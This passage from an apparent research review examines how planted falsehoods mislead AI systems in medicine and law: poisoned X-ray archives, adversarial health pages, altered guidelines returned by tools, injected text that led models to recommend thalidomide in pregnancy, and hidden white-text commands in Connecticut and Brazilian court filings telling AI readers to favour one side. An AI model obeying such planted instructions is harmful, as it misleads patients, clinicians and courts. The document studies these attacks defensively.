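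None of these figures is quite an adoption rate. The models had to accept or reject a claim, and nobody asked them to write advice for a patient. A model might accept the milk recommendation when asked about it and still leave it out of a summary. But the question also told the models to look for errors, and a nurse who asks for a summary gives no such hint. So the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 46%. GPT-4o and the others are also well behind the current models by now. (An earlier study by the same group, the subject of Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, comes up below with the evidence on warning prompts.)

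### Altered X-ray reports

Some medical systems retrieve images as well as text. Given a new chest X-ray, such a system finds the most similar X-ray in an archive and gives the model both that image and its written report. An altered report can therefore affect another patient's diagnosis.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, altered less than 1% of the entries in such archives. They changed the images slightly so that the retriever would pick them more often, and rewrote the reports while keeping them medically plausible. Some rewritten reports understated or exaggerated how serious a finding was. Others replaced the diagnosis with one that looks similar on an X-ray, or changed how soon the patient should have a follow-up scan.

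The team tested five models on chest X-rays and microscope images of tissue, and performance fell by 8.78% on average. The table shows scores for yes/no questions about one large set of chest X-rays. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 100 means it got everything right. The middle column gives results for two retrievers.

| Model | Clean archive | Archive with altered entries | Only questions where the system retrieved an altered entry |
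|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 63.5 and 66.7 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 65.9 | 55.4 and 51.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 41.3 | 28.7 and 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 40.6 | 33.8 and 29.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 36.8 and 30.8 | 14.0 |

GPT-5 answered about 87% of the questions correctly with the clean archive and 82–83% with the altered one. It got 75% right on questions where it saw an altered entry. With no archive it scored 61.3, so even the altered archive was slightly better than none on average. The harm fell on patients whose X-rays matched an altered entry, so an average over all patients mostly hides it.

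Yang and colleagues chose plausible changes because models often correct blatant ones. If a report names a disease that doesn't fit the image, the model can use its training to reject the diagnosis. Its training helps much less when two diagnoses fit the same shadow on a lung, or when "moderate" replaces "massive".

### A wrong allergy and a wrong treatment rule

General medical knowledge is even less help with facts about a single patient. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used simulated medication histories to test a scribe that could see as well as hear. The scribe got only 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, but one of them was an allergy to prawns, which it entered as "nil known".

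A medical reference can show that a treatment rule such as the cold-milk advice is false, but it doesn't list an individual patient's allergies. General knowledge even makes the scribe's false entry seem plausible, because most people aren't allergic to prawns and readers expect to see "nil known".

A wrong allergy entry in a patient's record endangers only that patient, whereas a wrong medical rule can harm every patient whose question brings it up. But many people have a chance to notice the wrong rule, while perhaps only the patient knows that the allergy entry is wrong.

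Other parts of the record can sometimes expose a false fact about a patient. Prescriptions for insulin make "no history of diabetes" doubtful, and a medication record shows whether a patient really stopped taking a drug. Grattan and colleagues' reviewer found errors this way. But people can overlook even glaring contradictions. AHRQ PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a man whose chart listed a cesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years, apparently because staff had copied them from his wife's chart.

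In a second PSNet case, a man was in hospital after a motorcycle crash. From day 5 to day 10, his doctors' notes repeated the same automatically filled examination, including the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 9 a nurse wrote that he couldn't move his legs, but the doctors didn't order another scan until day 13. It showed a large blood clot pressing on his spinal cord, and he left hospital almost completely paralyzed below the neck. A model summarizing that chart would have found several notes in which he could move and very few in which he couldn't. The doctors' notes were one observation copied forward, so counting notes would have favored the wrong answer.

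The remedy is to trace a fact to where it was first observed, which is the laboratory for a potassium level and usually the patient for an allergy. The nurse in the Annie case solved the problem by asking. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found that patients are often the ones who notice a scribe's mistakes, according to The Next Web. Checking with patients works less well when they are unconscious or confused, or never see their notes.

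Giving an automated checker access to the chart helps it catch an AI agent's errors, but not false statements in the chart itself. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested whether six models could find errors that researchers had put into 416 records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The models were much better at telling unsafe actions from correct ones when they could see the data returned from the patient's record, although misreported clinical values remained the hardest errors to detect. Combining the models with a rule-based checker that had the full record caught 97% of the errors. The charts in that experiment were accurate. If a chart wrongly lists a patient's allergies as "nil known", a checker that relies on it will approve an order for a drug the patient is allergic to.

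## False medical papers, guidelines and tool results

When a medical paper or guideline is false, there are usually correct sources on the same subject, but there rarely are for an error about a single patient. The correct sources help only if they are in the model's context and the model gives them more weight than the false one.

### A disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. It supposedly resulted from blue light from screens and caused sore eyes and discolored eyelids. The team wanted to see whether language models would filter out false information from the web. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts about it appeared on March 15, and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) followed on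 April 26 and May 6.

The preprints were easy to recognize as fakes. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the acknowledgments thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Chatbots still described the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

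The published accounts don't establish whether the chatbots had learned about bixonimania in training or found it in a live web search. Some questions named the disease, and a model may answer as if a disease were real even when it has never seen the name. Other questions mentioned only eyelid discoloration and blue light, so a model that answered "bixonimania" to one of those must have got the word from the planted texts.

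The earliest answers probably came from a live search, because developers usually collect training data months before they release a model, and these answers appeared within about six weeks of the blog posts. The first preprint went up only on April 26, so some of the answers may have drawn on the blog posts alone. By 2025, when ChatGPT could still point users to bixonimania, newer models might have learned the name in training.

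The preprint server has taken down both papers, but this helps only if the chatbots found them by searching the web. Repeating the test now wouldn't show whether they did. Bixonimania has its own Wikipedia page, so an answer that calls it a hoax may only reflect what has been written about the hoax. The episode also doesn't show how often chatbots repeated the papers' false claims, because the accounts quote striking answers without saying how many ordinary ones the team received.

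According to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026), three researchers at a medical institute in India, like the chatbots, treated the preprints as legitimate and cited them in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. *Cureus* retracted their article in March 2026. Until then, a corpus limited to peer-reviewed work would have excluded the fake preprints but included the article that relied on them. A retraction also doesn't remove copies that a hospital has already stored, a problem discussed below with the removal of false documents.

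### References to papers that nobody wrote

The *Cureus* paper cited papers that existed but were false, though citing papers that don't exist is a more common fault. In a May 2026 audit in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with such references rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

These figures measure fabricated references, not false findings. A chatbot may have added fabricated references to the introduction of a sound clinical trial, and a fraudulent trial may cite only real papers. Citations to the bixonimania preprints would have passed a reference check because the preprints existed. Even in early 2026, fewer than 0.4% of the papers contained a fabricated reference.

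An advisory system can retrieve a claim that cites a nonexistent paper, and the citation makes the claim look better supported than it is. The model typically sees only a passage of the article that makes the claim, so it may not have the full reference to check.

### A single false page

The damage one false health page does depends heavily on who wrote it and why. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 of them about COVID-19. Human assessors had already sorted web pages on each question into correct and incorrect. The team added false pages that a language model had written by six methods, including reversing the claims in a correct page and writing a new page to support the wrong answer.

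Each model answered with one page or none in its context, and another model judged whether the answer took the correct side. The table gives the share of correct answers to the 27 questions that weren't about COVID-19, when they were worded neutrally.

| Page in the context | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 70.4% |
| Correct web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
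| Real web page with the wrong answer | 37.7% | 43.4% | 36.0% |
| Correct page with its claims reversed | 34.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |
| False page written from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

The real web pages were presumably written for people, not to fool a model, so they are the closest thing in the experiment to accidental falsehoods. They still cut GPT-4.1's accuracy by more than half. Pages written from scratch did far more harm. Amirshahi and colleagues think this is because such a page lacks the awkward wording of existing misinformation. It also addresses exactly the question the user asks, whereas a real page may mention it only in passing.

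The models answered COVID-19 questions more accurately than general ones. GPT-5 answered 80.2% of the COVID-19 questions correctly when given a real but wrong page, and 31.1% when given a page written from scratch. The general questions included folk remedies, such as duct tape for warts, that get much less public debate. The team suggests that developers trained their models specifically to resist pandemic misinformation. The training data may also simply have contained more about COVID-19, which would fit the earlier evidence that models stick to well-known facts better than obscure ones.

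The wording of a question affects accuracy less than the page does. In one version, the user assumed the wrong answer, for example by saying that a doctor had recommended a useless treatment. With no page in the context, this lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the general questions from 88.9% to 66.7%. Adding a correct page raised it to 93.0%. With a wrong page written from scratch, accuracy stayed below 5% however the question was worded. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises when a question leans toward the truth and falls when it leans away. Their results include exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did best on real wrong pages about COVID-19 when the question leaned the wrong way.

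*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* reports similar results from a much larger test, with 10,932 medical questions and 11 model configurations. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the context contained a misleading statement. Falsehoods that invoked an authority succeeded 69.5% of the time, and invented exceptions to a medical rule succeeded 64.1% of the time. Invented exceptions are a particular concern for guidelines, because real guidelines contain many exceptions and a model can have learned the general rule but still have no way to tell that an exception is false. Clinicians who reviewed a selection of the cases saw potential for serious harm in 38.2% of them.

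### False evidence inside a patient's message

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, report an even higher rate. They simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a small commercial model. In half of them, software secretly added text to the patient's message before the model received it. The model gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of these 108 conversations and in four of the 108 unaltered ones. Because the text was added to the patient's message rather than to a document, the result is weaker evidence about poisoned documents than the rate suggests.

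The added text contained instructions, so this was prompt injection. Only five of the 12 medical scenarios also used fabricated evidence, such as a false meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) or an invented guideline excerpt. In those five, it is unclear whether the false evidence or the instructions influenced the model. The paper attributes complete success in the moderate-harm scenarios to fabricated evidence, but its own list shows that none of those scenarios used fabricated evidence. The added text also looked like part of the patient's own message, and a model may treat a user's message differently from a retrieved document.

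The most informative scenario involved thalidomide, a drug notorious for causing severe birth defects. Of the small models, Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend it to a pregnant patient, while the other two recommended it every time. Lee and colleagues then tried a refined version of the attack on stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Without the added text, none of the three recommended it. The models evidently contained the information needed to refuse, and no document in the context supplied it.

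Asking a follow-up question gave patients only a little protection. In the main experiment, the patient asked about safety after receiving the recommendation, and the manipulated advice persisted in 75 of the 108 altered conversations.

### When correct documents are there too

Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a correct page and a false one together. On the general health questions worded to lean toward the truth, the model had answered 1.7% correctly when given only a false page written from scratch. Adding a correct page raised this to 39.1% when the correct page came first and 45.0% when it came second, so the model still got most of the questions wrong.

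In *One Shot Dominance*, GPT-4o did better with an even mix of genuine and false documents. This is probably because an older model could already answer the questions without help and the false documents were altered versions of genuine ones.

The balance of correct and false passages changed the results more than their order did. With eight correct passages and two false ones, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly, even when the user assumed the wrong answer. With two correct passages and eight false ones written from scratch, it answered only about 4% of the general questions correctly. A hospital can benefit from this by keeping several sound sources on each common question, but so can an attacker who is able to add enough false pages.

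In another test, software ranked all the passages by relevance and kept the top ten. The collection held six machine-written pages for every correct one, so about 78% of its documents were planted. Ranking raised the share of machine-written falsehoods to 92–94% on average, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutrally worded general questions fell to 13.0%. That figure isn't an estimate for a real search engine, because so much of the collection was planted.

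Medical literature also contains much honest disagreement. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) took the official consumer leaflets for 1,476 medicines sold in Australia and turned their six standard headings into questions on topics such as dosage, side effects and interactions. They then collected research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 to answer the questions. Five open models answered from five abstracts at a time, which were either the most relevant, those that contradicted the others most, or those that contradicted the others least.

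The paper reports that contradictory abstracts lowered the models' average score by 18.2%, but the scores it lists for the five models give a drop of about 12%. Contradiction probably doesn't explain most of that drop, because the models also scored about 9% lower with the least contradictory abstracts than with the most relevant ones. The fairer comparison is between the least and the most contradictory abstracts, where scores differed by only about 3.5%.

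The score is also a poor guide to safety. It measures how many words an answer shares with the leaflet, so an answer that dropped the word "not" from a warning would score almost the same. The models had instructions to say when the evidence was insufficient, but a model that did so when given five conflicting abstracts would have scored badly, even though that may have been the best available answer.

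The experiment also did not isolate the effect of old documents. Its relevance ranking gave some extra weight to newer abstracts, so age and relevance changed together. To test whether outdated evidence misleads a model, researchers would need to give it an old recommendation and its replacement, with and without their dates.

The study does show how often abstracts retrieved for the same question may disagree. An automated checker compared each abstract with the others for its question and gave about 29% of them an average contradiction score of 0.8 or more out of 1. Some of these probably describe studies of different patients or doses and don't really conflict. Still, a filter that treats every disagreement as a sign of tampering would reject a large amount of genuine research.

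### Altered guidelines from a tool

An AI agent may look up a guideline by calling a tool, and it has little reason to doubt the result. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* that developers usually test whether an agent can use its tools but seldom test what it does when a tool returns false information.

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, tested whether models could identify altered medical guidelines. Omar also led the Mount Sinai study of discharge notes. For the new experiment, the team wrote 500 emergency and inpatient cases and paired each with two guideline excerpts, one authentic and one with a single alteration. They put both excerpts into the prompt as results from "Tool A" and "Tool B" and asked 21 models which was more trustworthy. The test didn't require the models to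 choose which tool to call or to write a treatment plan.

They picked the altered guideline in 40.6% of 10,500 choices, where guessing would have given about 50%. The supplement breaks down the results by type of alteration:

| Alteration | Choices that went to the altered guideline |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 58% |
| Dose changed | 48% |
| Advice extended to the wrong patients | 46% |
| Contraindication removed | 46% |
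| Allergy information removed | 46% |
| False endorsement added | 43% |
| Recommendation reversed | 40% |
| Instructions to the model added | 38% |
| Invented citation added | 34% |
| Guideline marked as outdated | 7% |

The main text of *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* gives higher rates, such as 61.7% for missing drug warnings and 54.9% for missing allergy information. But its counts for eight of the ten alterations add up to 5,117 wrong choices, more than the 4,266 it reports for the whole experiment. The supplement's counts add up to about the correct total, so they are safer to use.

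Most of the mistakes seem to come from the order of the guideline excerpts. The models chose the first one in about 73% of cases. They were right 82.3% of the time when the authentic excerpt came first and 36.7% when the altered one did. GPT-4o-mini picked the first excerpt in 96% of cases, so it was hardly comparing them.

This also casts doubt on the finding that missing warnings are the most dangerous alteration. Eleven of the 21 models made exactly 24 mistakes on the 40 cases with a missing warning, and 12 made exactly 31 mistakes on the 70 cases with a missing contraindication. Such repeated counts would be expected if the models detected no difference between the excerpts and chose the first, and if the altered guideline happened to come first in 24 of the warning cases and 31 of the contraindication cases. The gap between 58% and 46% would then be due to chance in how the excerpts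 were shuffled. DeepSeek Reasoner, the most accurate model overall, also made 24 mistakes on missing warnings, yet it rejected 94% of the guidelines with missing allergy information. Perhaps some of the pairs with a missing warning barely differed.

The models' explanations fit this reading. In about two thirds of the 1,327 wrong choices reviewed, the model described the two guidelines as identical or equivalent. A deleted warning leaves nothing odd on the page, so to notice it a model has to compare the excerpts line by line or already know that the drug needs a warning. An invented citation or an order addressed to the model adds text that a careful reader can find suspicious, but some models drew the wrong conclusion even from such text. In one case, GPT-4o-mini took an inserted command as a sign of a standardized procedure.

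A guideline marked as outdated was by far the easiest to reject. In the supplement's example, the two versions give the same medical advice and differ only in date and status, so choosing the old one would have harmed nobody. The result is still encouraging for accidental errors, because a hospital that forgets to delete an old guideline usually leaves its date on it. An attacker, however, can give a forged guideline any date. The date also helps only if it reaches the model, and software that splits documents into passages can easily separate a recommendation from the title page that marks it as expired.

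How much a correct document helps therefore depends on what accompanies it. Models chose correctly 93% of the time when they saw an authentic guideline next to an honestly labeled old one, but only 54% of the time, scarcely better than chance, when the other guideline had a contraindication quietly removed. They may do worse than either in real lookups, because a guideline tool often returns only one result and nobody asks the model whether to trust it.

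### What lowered the rates

Gorenshtein and colleagues compared models but didn't test a defense. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 71.2% correct, while the other 18 averaged 57.4%. The test included small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 but not the strongest models available at the time, so current agents may do considerably better.

A model's stated confidence was not very useful for spotting wrong choices. It averaged 0.75 for right choices and 0.68 for wrong ones, and it was 0.9 or higher in about 40% of the wrong choices. Asking each question twice, with the excerpts in opposite orders, would probably work better, because a model that changes its choice when only the order changes isn't basing that choice on the content. This check would reveal guesses, but it wouldn't show which guideline is authentic.

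Changing the system around the model can also help. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes an application for writing medical reports that was redesigned so the model could access only the data and functions it needed. In 500 attack trials with five models, the redesign reduced the success rate of attacks through poisoned documents in the corpus from 31% to 10%, and of attacks through text hidden in data fields from 42% to 25%. The share of accurate reports also rose, from 72.5% to 86.5%.

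Restricted access works best against attacks that need the model to do something unusual, such as disclose another patient's record, and none of those attacks succeeded after the redesign. It works less well against a false dose in a guideline, because the model only has to do its normal job of reading the guideline and writing down the dose. The paper therefore calls for checking clinical conclusions without relying on the model. As a next step, it proposes having ordinary software handle clinical values directly. If the application itself copied a potassium result from the laboratory database into the report, a false figure elsewhere in the documents could no longer replace it unnoticed.

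## False material in court filings and legal databases

Almost everyone who writes in a patient's chart is trying to help the patient, though some make mistakes. In a lawsuit, the opposing side is trying to win, and it writes much of what a lawyer's AI model reads. A court's model reads documents from two sides that each want a favorable ruling.

Partisan filings are normal, so the model has to keep track of who made each claim. If a tenant claims in his brief that he gave notice in March, a summary should attribute the claim to him rather than state it as fact, because the landlord may be able to disprove it.

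Lawyers also rely on earlier decisions as authority. A decision supports an argument only if it exists, the court decided what the lawyer claims, and no later ruling or statute has displaced it. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A decision that a higher court has since overruled could pass both checks. It's also hard for a model to spot. An expired medical guideline usually has a date on it, but the text of a decision doesn't change when another court overrules it. The later ruling is in a different document, which the retriever may not fetch, so a system needs a separate record of which decisions are still in force.

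### How a fake case got into two databases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in federal court in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that an AI model had invented. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a ruling by a federal appeals court. In his sanctions order of June 22, 2023, Judge Castel named the fake cases and attached a copy of *Varghese* with a watermark warning readers not to cite it.

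Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal research databases, then added his opinion. According to UNC Law Library, both initially included the full text of the fake case, *Varghese*, and linked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, they had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

The judge was trying to warn people about a hallucination, but accidentally turned it into a poisoned document by passing it on. The watermark was clear to a human reader but evidently didn't stop either database from processing the text like any other case. The image works better because people can still inspect the fake while text searches skip it. But a system that runs character recognition on every image would turn it back into text, and the databases have no control over copies of the court's original PDF.

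Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice above opinions that discuss suspected fake citations. Westlaw tells readers that a party's AI tools probably generated the citations, that they are "not attributable to the Court" and that links are unavailable. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a notice that the citations are unverifiable and possibly invalid. Both databases had sometimes linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation.

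Using these notices to filter opinions for a legal corpus would be unreliable. A librarian at UNC had an alert that searched for Westlaw's notice, and it stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording. The notice can also get lost when software splits the document into passages. Discarding every opinion with a notice would remove genuine rulings on lawyers' duties.

The table gives counts from early June 2026. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations.

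| US cases | Total | Federal | State or territorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis opinions with a notice | 889 | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw opinions with a notice | 797 | 645 | 152 |
| Charlotin's database | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |

About 60% of the cases in Charlotin's database involved people representing themselves, and the rest involved lawyers. All three counts include only cases in which someone noticed the problem and a court wrote about it.

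*Varghese* doesn't seem to have spread through later rulings. Other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's, but only one had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to describe the danger of fake cases while disciplining a lawyer. This is good evidence about courts, but it doesn't cover what chatbots tell their users or what lawyers write in private memos. *Varghese* is also probably the best-known fake case in American law, so people are unusually likely to recognize it.

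A fake citation is more dangerous when a court relies on it. UNC Law Library includes "at least one judge" among the people who have cited fake cases or misrepresented real ones. When a court order relies on a fake case, the fake is part of the court's reasoning. The order is genuine, so a tool that checks only whether the order exists will accept it. Westlaw's usual notice would be misleading on the order, because it attributes the error to a party and not to the court.

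### Hidden text in a Connecticut lawsuit

*Varghese* got into a database by accident, but Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, deliberately hid text in his filings. The court had denied his motion for a default judgment (a win because the other side failed to respond). On July 24, 2026, he filed another. In tiny white type on the white page, he instructed any AI model reading the document to agree with him and to treat the earlier denial as an error that needed correcting.

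According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Judge Walter Spader found the text when he was reading the case on paper and noticed odd stretches of white space in two filings. On July 31 he ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more text, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon video. At the hearing, Elliott described the original commands as an audit of the court's AI and the later messages as a joke.

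On August 6 Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott now has to bring paper copies to the clerk's office. The hidden commands hadn't affected any ruling, because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Spader's reasoning at length. Spader compared hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side can't see or answer. He said Connecticut's new AI rule requires people to verify what their own tools produce, so it doesn't cover someone who corrupts what another person's tool reads. He relied instead on the court's inherent authority and the duty of candor.

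*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an email in which Elliott defended himself to the news site 404 Media. He argued that if the court had no AI system, nobody would ever find the text, and if it had one, the audit would reveal it. This leaves out the possibility that a system obeys the commands and nobody notices, as well as the possibility that the defendant's lawyers used a model to read the filing.

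Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge who warned about a year earlier that summarizing tools read text that judges can't see. Lawyers who tested the idea found that some models flagged the hidden commands and others didn't.

Paper filing protects against this trick because white type doesn't show on the page. Character recognition software works from an image of the page, so it shouldn't find letters that exactly match the background, although Harris Beach Murtha writes that it picks up hidden text too. A program that reads the PDF's stored text will find those letters. The law firm Alston & Bird recommends pasting a PDF's text into a plain text editor before giving the file to a model. Anything that appears in the editor but not on the page deserves a closer look.

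### The Brazilian cases

Brazilian courts use AI more widely and have repeatedly found hidden text. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026, BBC News Brasil) describes the first three cases below, and *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) describes the fourth.

| Court | Apparent aim of the hidden text | Who found it | Response |
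|---|---|---|---|
| Labor court in Parauapebas, Pará | A superficial reply that left the claimant's documents unchallenged | The court, with its AI tool | Fine of R$84,200 for two lawyers |
| São Paulo state court | Free legal aid and urgent relief for the claimant | The court, with its own AI tools | Order to the lawyer to explain |
| Court in Ibirité, Minas Gerais | Summaries that favored the claimant over a bank | The bank's lawyers | Fine of R$8,100 |
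| Supreme Court | A model that refused its instructions | The court's technical staff | Fine of R$5,000 |

The Pará case was the closest precedent Spader could find. The court's tool, Galileu, identified the hidden text while the judge was reviewing the claim, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. But the command seems to have been meant for a model used by the defendant's lawyers, because replying to a claim and challenging its documents is the defendant's job. The claimant's two lawyers said publicly that they wanted to protect their client from AI.

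The claimant won part of that case. An article from OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso state bar association, links the result to the defendant's failure to respond. If that is correct, the defendant never filed the reply that the command was meant to weaken.

Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* took the case as a sign that court AI tools can detect such attacks. They evidently can sometimes, but a successful detection doesn't show how many attempts get through. The São Paulo petition dated from 2025, and the court found its hidden text only in May 2026.

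It can also be hard to establish who hid the text. The lawyer in the Supreme Court case said that a colleague had given him the finished document and he had only filed it. The São Paulo lawyer's firm said that many people work on its filings. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the lawyer in an earlier Supreme Court case admitted the tactic and said he had acted out of anguish. Cristiano Zanin, one of the justices in that case, denied using AI for his votes.

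Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts' administration, responded in June with *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (CNJ, 2026), a proposal on how courts should prevent, detect and investigate hidden commands. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that by November the Superior Court of Justice, a high court separate from the Supreme Court, had found such commands in at least 40 filings. That figure can't show how common the practice is without the number of filings searched.

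There's no sign that hidden text changed a ruling in any of these cases. The cases are better evidence that people will try to manipulate legal AI than that such attempts succeed. The hidden texts were also prompt injections. A false fact that a lawyer states in ordinary black type would be harder to detect, because it leaves no odd white space and contains no command for a tool to flag.

### Checking claims against real decisions

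When a brief openly misstates a case, someone has to read the case to catch the error. Demir and Canbaz tested how well models do this in *When Citations Mislead?* (2026). Their benchmark, PARCEL, uses the short explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as a note that the court upheld bail for a man who had threatened to shoot police officers.

Demir and Canbaz built a set of 3,396 claims about 85 New York Court of Appeals decisions from 2024 and 2025. A language model first wrote 849 accurate claims, guided by 180 examples from real briefs. It then turned these into false claims, with access to the full decision so that the wording would fit. Half of the claims in the set contradict the decision, and a quarter add something it doesn't contain.

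Seven models read full decisions, each paired with one claim, and classified the claim as supported, refuted or not found. Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the models wrongly marked as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those absent from it. Gemini 3 Flash made this mistake on 3.7% of the absent claims, and Llama on 48.8%.

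| False claim | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Changes a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| Reverses the outcome | 96% |
| Swaps a name or statute for another in the same decision | 91% |
| Attributes the majority's view to a dissent, or the reverse | 86% |
| Adds a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence | 81% |
| Has the court declining to address an argument that the decision never mentions | 80% |
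| Adds a precedent that the decision doesn't cite | 72% |

Demir and Canbaz call the added precedents the hardest problem, but much of that result comes from one weak model. Llama got only 24% of them right, while the other six models got 73–95%. Confusing a dissent with the majority may be harder to solve, because the quoted words do appear in the decision and a checker that only looks for matching text will miss the error.

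Some of the mistakes are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the decision gave only the section number of the traffic law. Models often marked the claim as supported, which Demir and Canbaz count as an error even though they accept that the description is legally accurate. This standard is strict but reasonable for a checker, because a model that fills gaps from its own knowledge could also approve a statement that is true in general but that the court never made.

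The top score may be slightly inflated too. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the examples from real briefs and apparently also wrote the claims, so it may have had an advantage in classifying them.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because only eight claims fooled all seven. But by their figures, a simple majority vote looks worse than using Gemini 3 Flash alone, which was wrong on about 3% of the claims, while at least four models were wrong on 4.65%. A second model would help more if it checked only the claims that the first had approved, although this would produce more false alarms.

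False claims are also much rarer in real briefs than in PARCEL, where they make up three quarters of the set. Suppose a brief contains 100 claims that cite decisions, and the decisions don't support five of them. At the average rates, a model would catch about four of the five and wrongly question about two of the 95 sound ones. A lawyer could check those roughly six claims by hand in an afternoon. The unsupported claim the model missed would be harder to find, because the model would have marked it as supported.

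PARCEL always gives the model the genuine decision. If someone altered the decision in the corpus, even a perfect checker would approve claims that matched the altered text. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a decision is still in force, so automated citation checking has to cover that separately.

### Contradictions planted in contracts and policies

A false claim about a published decision can be checked because the decision is available elsewhere. The notice period in a private contract may appear only in the contract and a few emails about it, so the best clue to an error is often a discrepancy between two documents.

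Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, planted contradictions in 50 synthetic documents for a fictional aerospace company, including contracts and compliance policies. A model picked an important sentence, wrote a direct contradiction of it and blended that into the same document or a related one. The contradictions concerned dates, numbers, procedures, the source of a statement, the scope of a rule, or whether the company required or banned something.

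People who evaluated the documents noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases. But annotators who were shown two sentences that might contradict each other, along with the surrounding text, agreed about 95% of the time on whether they did. It seems fairly easy to judge a conflict once the two sentences are side by side, but hard to find them.

The team compared three automated detectors: a small model trained to classify pairs of sentences, GPT-4o, and a combination of the two that in effect followed the more confident one when they disagreed. In the table, "correct flags" is the share of flagged pairs that really conflicted, and "found" is the share of real conflicts that the detector flagged.

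| Detector | Same document: correct flags | Same document: found | Two documents: correct flags | Two documents: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 37.0% | 81.6% | 16.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 76.3% | 31.9% | 88.2% |
| Combined | 89.5% | 89.5% | 66.1% | 76.5% |

Detectors did much worse when the conflicting passages were in two separate documents, which is the more relevant case for a system that retrieves from many files. About two thirds of GPT-4o's flags in these cases were false alarms. The combined detector had fewer false alarms, but it missed nearly a quarter of the conflicts. For example, it missed a conflict between a document that required a vendor to return or destroy confidential papers when the contract ended and another that let the vendor disclose confidential information to outsiders then.

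The shares of contradictions found may be too high. The test included only the planted contradictions and pairs that at least one detector had flagged, so an unplanned contradiction that all three detectors missed never counted as a miss. The planted sentences were also unusually blunt because the model was instructed to avoid words such as "however" and "although". Real contracts contain many exceptions and later amendments that are meant to contradict earlier terms, and a detector that flagged each one as an error would be of little use to a lawyer.

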